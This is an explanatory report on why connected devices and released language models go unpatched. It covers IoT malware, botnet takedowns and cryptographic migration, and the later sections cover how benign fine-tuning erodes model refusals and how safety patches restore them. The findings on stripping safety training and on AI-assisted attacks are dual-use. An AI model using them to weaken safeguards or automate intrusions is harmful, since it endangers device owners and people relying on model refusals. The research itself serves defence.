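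Bradley and Barrera concluded that vendors were not deploying available update standards. They recommended two documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, including the 2021 firmware architecture. But the traffic they analyzed came from a study published in 2019, so the devices could not have followed the finished documents. The results show that makers had built their own incompatible and sometimes unsafe update mechanisms, but they are weak evidence that makers ignored a standard.

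Some manufacturers had no update to deliver. *Superspreaders* (2021), a study carried out with the Dutch government, examined manufacturers whose devices malware had infected. Of 70 manufacturers, 53% offered firmware or software downloads. Some of the other 47% may have sent updates automatically, so that figure is an upper limit on the share that provided none. D-Link announced a patch for its DCS-5009L camera in July 2019, but Tay and colleagues could not find it anywhere, and the newest version they could download was still vulnerable.

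### Fixes that owners did not install

In a 2016 survey of 2,000 British consumers by Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, 31% said they updated their connected devices as soon as an update was available. Another 40% said they had never updated them. The same share thought updating was the job of the software developer or the manufacturer. Canonical sells software for such devices, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. People who said "never" may have owned devices that updated themselves or had no updates to install.

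Tay and colleagues found that about 1.71 million devices online belonged to models with an undisclosed flaw in at least one firmware version. For 1.04 million of those, the model's latest firmware was still vulnerable. Installing the newest version might have helped with the other 0.67 million, or 39%. That is an upper limit on the number of devices left vulnerable because owners didn't update. ZoomEye counted devices by model rather than by installed version, so some of those owners may already have updated, and the team could not test the newest firmware for every model.

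### Mirai and the limits of patching

Some of the best-known damage had little to do with missing patches. Mirai, malware that first spread in 2016, broke into cameras, routers and video recorders by trying lists of factory-set usernames and passwords. A device that still had its original password was as easy to break into with the newest firmware as with old firmware. A maker could have sent an update that forced owners to choose a new password, but it could also have avoided the problem by never shipping devices with a shared one. Britain's rules sensibly treat default passwords and support periods as separate duties.

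*Superspreaders* traced 31,950 devices infected with Mirai in 68 countries and found that nine vendors accounted for almost half of them, a pattern that was consistent across countries. Large vendors have more devices to infect, so the count alone does not prove that their products were worse, but a regulator could address a large part of the problem by dealing with a few companies.

Later malware relied more on unpatched flaws. *No Spring Chicken* (Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues, 2022) studied 17,720 samples of IoT malware from 2015 to 2020. The researchers ran some samples in an isolated environment, took others apart by hand, and then searched older collections for the same attack code. The earliest malware only guessed passwords. Across the whole period, the researchers identified 63 exploits aimed at 68 vulnerabilities in products from 49 manufacturers.

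On average, 29 months passed between the publication of a vulnerability and the first malware sample that exploited it. Some very old flaws raise this average, so vendors cannot assume they have two years to release a patch. For example, if attackers exploited four flaws after 3 months each and a fifth after 133 months, the average would also be 29 months, but a vendor that took a year to release a patch would be too late for four of the five.

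Attackers also kept using their exploits for an average of 23 months, and most were still in use when the study ended. On desktop computers, attackers mostly target the version just before the latest patch, because users soon update. IoT malware still contained attacks on flaws up to 12 years old, which suggests that enough devices remained unpatched to make those attacks worthwhile. The study does not show whether makers or owners were responsible for the missing patches.

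### Did optional wording cause the gap?

Mirai spread four years before the 2020 edition of ETSI's standard, and many of the devices in these studies were older than that edition too, so its choice between "should" and "shall" cannot explain how their makers behaved. The standard is also voluntary. A more plausible explanation is that makers neglected updates because no binding rule required them.

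Without such a rule, the remaining pressure on manufacturers comes from buyers, who need to know what support they are being offered. In September and October 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked up 184 connected products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to hearing aids. FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the manufacturers' product pages, or 88.6%, did not say how long software support would last. Staff found this information for 60 of the products by searching the web. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but the manufacturers' support pages gave an end date of 2028 for one product and said that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

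Staff spent at most three minutes on each product page and three on each search, and they did not open linked manuals or warranties. The survey therefore measures what an ordinary shopper would find, not everything the company had published. Staff chose most products from reviewers' lists of tested or recommended models, so lesser-known brands may do worse. The survey covers only disclosure, and a maker that publishes no date may still send regular updates. But it supports the previous section's economic argument, because shoppers can hardly favor products with better update promises if they cannot find those promises.

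Other causes, such as cheap hardware, could have produced much of the same record. Makers sell these devices in large numbers at low prices, and some devices lack the memory for a modern update mechanism. Hardware limits are a poor explanation for the routers and cameras that Tay and colleagues tested. Those had an average of more than six working firmware versions per model, so many of their makers could produce new firmware. Low prices may still explain why they did not spend money on more of it.

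Shared suppliers explain more, which is consistent with the five-year lag that Zhao and colleagues found in third-party components. But makers also neglected code they controlled. Tay and colleagues found the same flaw in two Asus routers, one past the end of support and one still receiving updates. In the routers' web-server programs, 60% of the functions shared more than 95% of their code, so a fix for the older router would probably have worked on the newer one too.

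Some devices went unpatched because users ignored updates, but this cannot explain the 1.04 million devices whose latest firmware was still vulnerable. An owner's inattention also does little harm if the device installs updates automatically, which ETSI's standard only recommends. When an owner seems to be at fault, the cause may therefore be a design choice that the standard left to the maker.

Short support periods matter a great deal. Tay and colleagues found 53 flaws that vendors acknowledged but left unpatched, and 39 of them affected products past the end of support. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021) counted 1.27 million unsupported D-Link devices online, of which 1.17 million were vulnerable. But 139 of the 312 vulnerable models that Tay and colleagues identified were still supported when the exploit became public. For 109 of those,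 the flaw remained undisclosed and unpatched. Longer support would not have been enough for these 109 models, because their makers did not fix the flaws while support lasted.

Isolating the effect of a binding rule would require comparing similar devices with and without one. Ebbers came closest, by comparing devices before and after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. He tracked "device age", which seems to mean the time since a device last received an update. Device age fell worldwide but rose by an average of 99 days in 28 of the "35 EU member states" that Fraunhofer ISI counts. The EU has never had more than 28 members, so that count must include other countries or be wrong.

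The comparison is a poor test of a mandatory update rule. GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data and does not require a camera maker to release firmware by a certain date, and the mix of devices in each country also changed during those years. At face value, the result suggests that regulation made matters worse, which Ebbers says may be because users came to believe that companies alone were responsible for updates. Given the comparison's limits, the result should not count for much on either side.

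Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Kumar, Shen and colleagues examined scans of 83 million devices in 16 million homes and found that the popular products and brands varied greatly by region. Nearly half of North American homes had an internet-connected television or streaming device, compared with fewer than 3% in South Asia, where most devices were surveillance cameras. One region may therefore have more unpatched devices than another because its people own more cameras. A rule in one country can also improve products sold elsewhere when a maker uses the same firmware in every market, which would hide part of the rule's effect.

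The British duty to publish a support period had applied for about five months when the FTC staff did their survey. A better test would repeat their three-minute search on the same brands' British and American websites, which would show whether the duty changed what shoppers see. To test the effect of a duty on the updates themselves, researchers could compare a manufacturer's products sold shortly before and shortly after 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin. Some differences between markets should be visible, because makers sometimes treat versions of one model differently by region. D-Link ended support for the American version of its DIR-825 router in 2015, while the Indian version still had support in 2025.

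None of these measurements isolates the effect of a mandatory rule. They do show that makers often could produce fixes and still left supported products vulnerable, as one would expect if nobody could make them act. A binding duty would plausibly reduce that part of the gap, though we don't know by how much. A duty on makers alone would do less about default passwords, late suppliers and owners who refuse updates.

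### Why delay now costs more

The malware that Al Alsadi and colleagues studied dates from before attackers could hand much of the work to AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model carry out a series of attack steps. Developers had built these frameworks for authorised security testing, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones.

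The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. These changes may matter more for unpatched devices than a new method would, because the devices' flaws are already public, often with a published exploit, and much of their protection came from attackers' limited time and attention.

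An example with invented numbers shows how cheaper attacks reduce the time a vendor has to deliver a patch. If an unpatched device has a 2% chance of compromise each month, its chance of compromise within 24 months is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. If cheaper attacks double the monthly chance to 4%, the 24-month chance rises to 62%. The vendor would have to deliver the patch in 12 months instead of 24 to bring the risk back to roughly 39%.

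AI could also help attackers find vulnerable device models that public disclosures omit. Tay and colleagues spent about 32 person-months assembling their collections of devices, exploits and vendor notices. An attacker needs only a published exploit and a way to try it on similar products, and an AI agent can try many variations with little human effort. Owners would have no warning, because no public notice names their model.

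The NCSC's evidence is limited because it comes from reports by organisations and includes no count of attacks on household devices. When the NCSC published its annual report earlier in November, officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A rise in AI-assisted attacks could partly reflect attackers changing tools. Still, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at a "once unimaginable" scale. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames part of the exposure on "tech on the cheap".

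Horne said that AI was also helping developers find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in many routers and cameras, had patched more than a thousand in a single month. A company that updates its own servers can apply those fixes almost at once, but a camera whose maker takes two years to adopt a new library goes without them for that long. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published fixes to find the camera's flaws.

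## What happens to a device when its vendor stops or disappears?

A camera owner with a slow vendor may still get a fix. That becomes less likely when the support period expires, the vendor closes, or the vendor has a fix but no way to install it on the device. The same flaw can remain in each case, but the people who could still do something about it differ.

### Support ends on schedule

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the federal government's civilian networks. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed attackers can use unsupported devices to get into newer systems that still receive updates.

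Criminals have also built a business on such devices. On 7 May 2025, the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warned that attackers were breaking into unsupported routers with variants of TheMoon, malware first discovered in 2014. Unlike Mirai, TheMoon needs no password. It scans for open ports, sends a command to a vulnerable script on the router, and may then use the router to find others to infect. Some of the recently infected routers had remote administration turned on, a setting that owners can turn off. The FBI said that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer received updates. A companion alert named 13 models, according to *Cybercriminal services target end-of-life routers, FBI warns* (Paganini, 2025).

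The attackers turned the routers into proxies, which relay other people's internet traffic to hide its source. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted*, published the same week, describes charges against four men over two services, Anyproxy and 5socks. 5socks advertised more than 7,000 proxies at $9.95 to $110 a month, and investigators believe the defendants made more than $46 million from the infected routers. These are allegations in a criminal case. Much of the harm fell on people other than the routers' owners. The owners did not know about the malware and, since a hijacked router usually keeps working, had little reason to buy a new one.

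### The vendor closes

Pebble, an early maker of smartwatches, announced in December 2016 that it was shutting down. Fitbit bought its software and hired some of its staff but did not continue making the watches. Fitbit kept Pebble's online services running until the end of June 2018, when a volunteer group called Rebble took over many of them on its own servers.

The volunteers could replace the servers because owners could point the phone app at a new address. The watch's operating system stayed largely as Pebble had left it. Google, which had since bought Fitbit, released most of the source code in January 2025, about eight years after the closure. It left out proprietary parts, including the Bluetooth software, so developers had to replace these before the code would run on a watch.

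Pebble had a buyer, a popular product and skilled fans, so its customers were luckier than most would be. The case concerns lost services more than attacks, but missing source code would have hindered a security fix too.

### The vendor cannot reach the device

In February 2022, American and British agencies exposed Cyclops Blink, malware that the Russian military hacking group Sandworm had put on WatchGuard firewalls and later on Asus routers. WatchGuard was still in business and released tools for detecting and removing the malware on the day of the agencies' advisory, according to *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet Controlled by the Russian Federation*. But owners had to run the tools and install the patch themselves. Thousands of devices were clean by mid-March, but most of the originally infected devices still had the malware.

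WatchGuard may never have been able to install such a fix remotely, so this is not a pure case of a lost connection, but the effect was the same. Requiring the vendor to make a fix would have changed nothing, because one existed within a day of the public warning.

### What each remedy depends on

Anyone who tries to protect such devices has to know where they are and be able to reach them. Sometimes they also need the signing key, the secret number a maker uses to sign its firmware. A device that checks signatures will reject new firmware from anyone without the key, however good the firmware is.

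| Remedy | Who acts, and by what authority | Inventory | Reachable device | Signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to replace equipment | The operator, under a government directive | Essential | Physical access is enough | Not needed |
| Court-authorised clean-up | Police, under a warrant | Addresses of infected devices | Essential, over the internet | Not needed for commands that leave the firmware alone |
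| Community firmware | Volunteers write it and the owner chooses to install it | Not needed | In the owner's hands | Needed if the device rejects outside firmware |
| Release or escrow of source code | The vendor, its buyer or an escrow agent, by choice or contract | Needed to find the affected owners | Needed to deliver any resulting fix | Often needed |
| Notice of closure | The closing manufacturer, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Contact details for users | Not needed | Not needed |

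### Orders to replace unsupported equipment

On 5 February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02. It covers "edge devices", such as routers and firewalls, that connect a federal civilian agency's network to the outside world. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* (2026) sets out the timetable:

- Agencies must immediately update unsupported software to a supported version where one exists, unless this would disrupt a critical function.
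- Within three months, they must report which devices on CISA's list they have.
- Within 12 months, they must remove listed devices whose support has ended by 5 February 2027.
- Within 18 months, they must remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified.
- Within 24 months, they must have a continuing process that finds devices nearing the end of support and removes them before that date.

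The last duty is the most useful, because an agency that meets it never has an unsupported device on its network edge. Removing a device also eliminates the flaw without the vendor's help. However, the agencies pay for the replacements, so the directive pressures manufacturers only indirectly, through what the government buys next.

The sources disagree about how binding the directive is. CyberScoop's *CISA tells agencies to stop using unsupported edge devices* reports that CISA has no authority to make agencies carry out its orders, although they usually try to. CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive from September 2025, cites a federal statute that requires agencies to comply with such directives. Both accounts can be right if agencies have a legal duty that CISA cannot enforce with a fine. A CISA official told reporters that the new directive was less about "forcing" agencies than about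 working with them.

It is too early for results, since the first removal deadline is 5 February 2027. Even then, outsiders may struggle to judge compliance, because CISA does not plan to publish its device list.

The 2025 emergency directive set different requirements for Cisco firewalls depending on when their support ended. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in the firewalls and had altered the read-only memory on some of them so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. CISA gave agencies five days to permanently disconnect older firewalls whose support ended by 30 September 2025. Agencies that couldn't do so had to install the latest update, explain why they still needed the device and plan its removal. For firewalls with support until August 2026, agencies had about a day to install the current update and 48 hours to install each later one.

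Agencies then reported some devices as patched when they had updated them to versions that were still vulnerable, according to a CISA finding quoted in Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed*. CISA was tracking active attacks on such versions inside federal agencies. It discovered the mistake because it had asked for enough detail to check the agencies' answers. If the form had asked only whether each device was patched, the agencies would have appeared to comply.

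Even compiling the inventory takes work. *Telecommunications*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviews the different methods that selected agencies used between 2019 and December 2025 to search for one category of restricted equipment. Households have no inventory, and the directive does not apply to them or to private companies. It also exempts operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as pumping water, where old devices are especially hard to replace.

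### Court-authorised clean-ups

The police can sometimes remotely access a router that its vendor no longer supports. In the United States, they need a warrant, and until 2016 a judge could generally authorise a search only within one of the country's 94 federal court districts. The devices in a botnet are spread over many districts, and officials considered it impossible in practice to get 94 warrants at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that an amendment to the federal rules of criminal procedure, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), now lets one judge authorise remote searches across districts.

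The FBI applied for a warrant under this rule to act against the KV Botnet, according to its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had used the botnet to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. MITRE's *KV Botnet Activity* dates the botnet to October 2022. The vast majority of its routers were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer supported, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. In December 2023, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked them from contacting the machines that controlled the botnet.

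The flaw remained, and restarting the router also undid the FBI's protective changes and left it open to reinfection. The U.S. Department of Justice publicly acknowledged this and urged owners to replace the routers. It notified owners directly where it could find their contact details and otherwise asked their internet providers to notify them.

The hackers began rebuilding the botnet two days after a judge signed the warrant on 6 December, according to CenturyLink's *KV-Botnet*. They worked for eight hours on 8 December, nearly ten on the 9th and one on the 11th, and contacted more than 3,000 internet addresses. Most of these belonged to Netgear, Cisco and DrayTek network equipment and Axis cameras. The hackers did not necessarily infect every device they contacted, and reports from February 2024 said the group was struggling to restore the botnet.

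Computer Weekly's *China's Volt Typhoon rebuilds botnet in wake of takedown* (2024) describes a significant comeback by November, nine months after the takedown became public. Cyber Daily quotes an estimate by the security company SecurityScorecard that about 30% of the Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers it observed over 37 days "may have been compromised". The estimate doesn't separate routers the FBI had cleaned from the rest, so it isn't a reinfection rate. Most of the devices in the rebuilt botnet were in Asia, where an American warrant has no force. The clean-up probably gave owners some months to replace their routers, but they weren't required to do so.

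A later FBI operation made changes that seem to last longer. Russian military intelligence had used known flaws to steal the login details of thousands of TP-Link routers, then changed their settings so that some requests for websites went to servers it controlled. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the FBI had sent commands to affected routers in the United States to restore the settings and block the attackers' original way in (*Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*). Owners can reverse the FBI's changes with a factory reset or through the router's settings page, but the announcement does not say whether a restart would also reverse them. The FBI still advised owners to install the newest firmware and replace unsupported models.

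Authorities have also gone after the businesses that sell access to infected routers. They seized the Anyproxy and 5socks web domains in 2025. In March 2026, they seized a few dozen more in a case against SocksEscort, a service that exploited thousands of home routers, according to the IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026). Seizing a domain shuts down the seller's website but does not repair the routers, so another gang can infect them again.

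All these operations work only on devices that are reachable over the internet. The police also clean up only vulnerable devices that are already infected. Broader powers might let them act earlier, but they would then be changing the property of people who had not yet been attacked.

### Volunteers, source code and escrow

Volunteers can remove a flaw from a device its vendor has abandoned, while the police can only work around it. OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, grew out of code that Linksys published for one of its models in the early 2000s. Linksys had built its firmware on Linux, whose licence requires companies that distribute it to share their source code. A router that OpenWrt supports can still receive fixes years after its maker's last update.

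Many devices can't run volunteer-maintained firmware such as OpenWrt. Volunteers need to know how the hardware works, and the device must accept firmware that its maker did not sign. It also needs enough storage and memory, and OpenWrt has dropped routers with only 4 megabytes of storage or 32 megabytes of working memory. Volunteers have no duty to keep supporting a device. Even when a device is supported, its owner has to hear of the project and risk disabling the router by installing the wrong file. Owners who never install the maker's updates are unlikely to replace a device's whole operating system.

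With escrow, a vendor deposits its source code with a neutral party, who releases it if a stated event occurs, such as bankruptcy. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes require this in their contracts. A household that buys one camera lacks the bargaining power to do so, so a law or certification scheme would have to require the deposit. The deposit must be current and include the tools that turn source code into working firmware, and someone must pay engineers to use it.

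The signing key is the hardest part. Without it, a successor may have a complete fix that no device will accept. But if the escrow agent published the key, attackers could sign malicious firmware for every device of that model. It would be safer to transfer the key to a single successor with a duty to protect it. Or the vendor could send a last update that lets each owner authorise other firmware if they have physical access to the device. The vendor would have to prepare that update while it still had staff.

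The Cyber Resilience Act leaves most of this up to manufacturers. Its recitals encourage them to consider releasing source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will keep fixing flaws. The Act does require manufacturers to keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. This would help someone who resets an old device, although a bankrupt company may have no one to keep the download site running. A manufacturer that is closing must also notify its users, which gives them time to replace or disconnect a product if the company knows who they are. The duty to notify does not apply yet, so there is no record of how well it works.

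### Devices with cryptography that nobody can replace

A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 raises the same problem for devices that have no other known flaw. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent.

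The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a vendor cannot remove them by fixing a programming mistake and has to move to a different algorithm. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended, which they can do because they control those systems.

Some devices cannot change the algorithm that checks their firmware. The first code a device runs when it starts often sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, together with the algorithm and public key that check the rest of the firmware. Makers do this so that an attacker cannot replace the code, and ETSI's standard allows it. If the algorithm became breakable in practice, an attacker might be able to forge the maker's signature and install firmware that the device would accept as genuine.

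A maker that can replace a device's signature algorithm must do so before attackers can forge the old signatures, because the device uses the old algorithm to verify the update that installs the new one. Once signatures can be forged, the device cannot distinguish a genuine update from a malicious one. A device whose support has ended will not get the replacement in time unless its maker makes an exception, which a maker that has gone out of business cannot do. If the maker relies on owners to install updates, those who delay may end up with devices that can no longer verify who sent an update.

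Signature size can also be a problem for constrained devices, such as a sensor with a few kilobytes of working memory and a slow radio link. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, take at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a widely used older type.

The owner of a device with fixed cryptography can put it behind a newer gateway that encrypts its traffic before it leaves the building. This protects the data in transit but does not repair the device's check on its own firmware. Owners cannot tell which devices need replacing until someone names the affected algorithms, but an organisation can already list which algorithms its devices use and whether anyone can change them. Few household products come with that information. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin about six months after the two AI companies expect to finish their own migration, so manufacturers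 can keep selling devices with fixed cryptography in Europe for most of 2027 before those duties apply.

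## Can a released AI model be patched?

A programmer who repairs router firmware can usually fix a fault in one place. If the code never checks the length of a password, the programmer adds the check and tests it. A language model has no single faulty line to correct, because it computes each word of an answer from billions of weights, and the same weights shape its answers on unrelated subjects. If a model gives dangerous advice about medicines, its developer has to change the weights, or the software around them, until the bad answers become rare, and then check that nothing else got worse.

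Software developers call it a regression when an update damages something that used to work. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) measured regressions in Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. Each patch was a small set of learned numbers placed in front of every prompt. The first patch, for toxic language, cut the model's toxic rate from 100% to 43% on prompts that tend to provoke such language, but a score for gender bias rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.70. When the researchers trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the bias score fell to 0.03, but the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though they had mixed examples from the first task into the training. They also trained a separate patch for each problem and averaged the two, which returned the toxic rate to 100%.

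This comparison used one fairly small model and fewer than 300 prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. Still, a software vendor can normally fix two unrelated bugs in one release without either fix undoing the other.

It is also harder to confirm that a fix worked. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical fine-tune that refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one standard test but 22.1% in another. A developer who ran only the first test might have called the model safe. Some models let users turn step-by-step reasoning on or off. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that this can change how safe the answers are even though the weights stay the same, so a developer has to test a fix in both modes.

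### Kinds of revision

The times in this table for further training, add-on weights and weight arithmetic come from tests on models with up to about nine billion weights. The leading models are much larger, so these methods would take longer on them.

| Revision | Time | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Usually months to train | The developer makes them, and each holder of a copy installs them |
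| Further training | Hours | Anyone with the weights, the hardware and suitable training data |
| Add-on weights | About two hours to train, under a second to attach | Anyone with the weights of a compatible model |
| Weight arithmetic | Seconds | Anyone with the weights and two related models for reference |
| Unlearning | Another training run | Anyone with the weights and examples of what to remove and what to keep |
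| Input or output filter | No change to the model | Whoever runs the model |
| System prompt | Minutes to write | Whoever runs the model |

Replacing all the weights lets a developer correct many flaws at once, but it can also change everything else about the model. A later version is not necessarily safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compared successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that safety changed between them. Replacement is also slow. Arif and colleagues put the usual pace at one or two major releases a year, which leaves users with known flaws between releases.

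A developer can train a model further, starting from its existing weights and adding examples of the answers it should give. Someone who has fine-tuned a model can also repeat the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects the model's refusals, but only if they still have the original fine-tuning data. Seth and colleagues tried this second method on a small Llama model that had almost stopped refusing harmful requests after training on computer code. Its average refusal rate across seven tests rose from 13.6% to 89.0%.

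Weight arithmetic is much faster. Researchers give a copy of a model extra safety training, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add the difference to a fine-tune of the same model. This raised the refusal rate of the Llama model fine-tuned on code to 68.0%. It also raised the rate of a larger Llama model, which had lost little of its safety training, from 77.5% to 96.7%.

Unlearning trains a model away from a list of unwanted content and uses a second list to preserve what it should keep, so someone must be able to write down the harm. Unlearning gave the highest refusal rate on the code model, 99.1%, but that figure could also reflect a model that refuses too readily. Seth and colleagues also warn that unlearning may suppress behaviour without erasing it, since other researchers have seen removed behaviour return after light further training.

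Repairs to the weights can cause severe regressions. In the same study, a method called SCRUB left a model unable to solve any problems on a school mathematics test. Another method raised the score on that test 8.9 points above that of the damaged fine-tune. A developer who measured only refusals would have missed both effects.

Add-on weights leave the original model intact. The operator loads them with the model as a small extra file and can remove them if something goes wrong, so they are the closest equivalent to an ordinary software patch. In tests by Arif and colleagues, an add-on of 40 million numbers took 2.3 hours to train and reduced toxicity by 73%. Their prefix, with only about 200,000 numbers, took 1.7 hours and reduced toxicity by 69%. Both results require a safer model whose answers the patched model can learn to imitate.

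A new system prompt is the easiest revision to make, but it may achieve little. When the same researchers told the models to "Generate safe responses", toxicity barely fell. Newer models may follow such instructions better than the ones they tested.

A filter leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot make the model itself worse. The filter's maker can revise it whenever a new kind of misuse appears. But a filter can block legitimate requests, and anyone running a downloaded model can choose not to use one.

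### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, could make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Later studies have repeated the finding on newer models.

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on up to five subjects each, for 16 combinations in total. In 15 of them, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than the original. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. The effect of training on code ranged from 0.3 points on one model to 64.5 on another, so the subject alone is not enough to predict the loss. The team ran each combination only once, which makes small differences unreliable, though not a drop of 64 points.

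Standard tests can miss the loss. The same team fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to advise on credit risk. Its general refusal rate fell by only 4 points, to 87.5%, but it no longer refused any of the prompts that pushed it towards unfair lending. It justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion in 96% of its answers, up from 67% before. Repairs brought this down to 83%, still above the original 67%, while the general refusal rate rose to 97.5%. A lender who looked only at that rate would have thought the repaired model safer than the original.

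The evidence on whether medical fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards is mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned for medicine, which did worse on all six safety measures, including handling contradictory information and treating demographic groups fairly. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always weaken safeguards, but whoever does it has to test whether it has.

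Fine-tuning can make a model less safe, and general damage to the model does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports exploratory tests of this on one small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 14.1 percentage points, while random weight changes of the same size produced no detectable rise. The rate also rose by 4.5 points after a different fine-tune that made the model better at summarising news.

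A more likely reason is that safety training makes fairly shallow changes to a model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research suggesting that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, which later training can easily disturb. In models that process speech and sound, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left intact the model's internal ability to detect harmful requests. If the same is true of text models, it would help explain why a small patch can sometimes restore refusals. Researchers still disagree about how neatly safety can be separated from a model's other abilities.

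Some companies fine-tune hosted models for their customers and screen the customers' data for harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that screening cannot prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safeguards, because data with no harmful examples can weaken them too.

### Why a fix to the base model does not reach its fine-tunes

Once training ends, a fine-tune is unaffected by changes to its base model. Suppose one weight in the base is 0.50 and fine-tuning moves it to 0.60. If the developer later corrects a flaw in the base by lowering that weight to 0.42, the weight in the fine-tune stays at 0.60.

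The fine-tune's maker can incorporate the developer's correction in two ways. One is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model. This takes the original data, the hardware and some hours of work, and may weaken the new safety training just as it weakened the old. The other is to add the correction of −0.08 to the fine-tuned weight, which gives 0.52. Doing this for billions of weights is quick, but it produces a model that neither the developer nor the fine-tune's maker has tested, and the correction may interfere with what the fine-tune learned.

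Some fine-tunes are add-on weights in a separate file, which users can load on top of the corrected base. But the add-on was trained to work with the old weights, so it too needs new tests. Seth and colleagues conclude that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to measure and repair the loss. That may be a hobbyist or a small company with no duty to do either.

### One patch for many fine-tunes

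A portable safety patch would spare each maker this work, since the base model's developer could prepare one patch and others could add it to any fine-tune of that base. In earlier attempts, a patch strong enough to repair a badly damaged model could ruin a healthy one. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with RESTA, an existing patch based on weight arithmetic. As RESTA's strength increased, the share of safe answers from a model trained on harmful data rose from 10.5% to 74.4%. At the same strength, the score of another customer's harmless model on its own task, summarising conversations, fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

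With TRACE, the provider simulates a fine-tune that gradually loses its safety training, and adjusts the patch after every step so that it restores refusals without harming ordinary tasks. This exposes the patch to both mild and severe damage. The provider trains the patch once for each base model and can then add it to any customer's fine-tune in about half a second.

Li and colleagues tested the patch on two models, one with eight billion weights and one with nine billion. With the patch, at least 94% of answers to harmful requests were safe, and accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' accuracy. Another method, SafeDelta, was as safe as the patch when the training data mixed harmful and harmless examples, but it reduced one model's mathematics score from 40% to 2%.

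These are strong results for a provider that hosts its customers' fine-tunes, because it can apply the patch itself and customers cannot remove it. The researchers left two things to future work: attacks designed to get around the patch, and requests close to the line between harmful and acceptable. A patch that restores refusals so thoroughly may also make the model refuse some requests it should answer.

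### How the Safety Direction Adapter works

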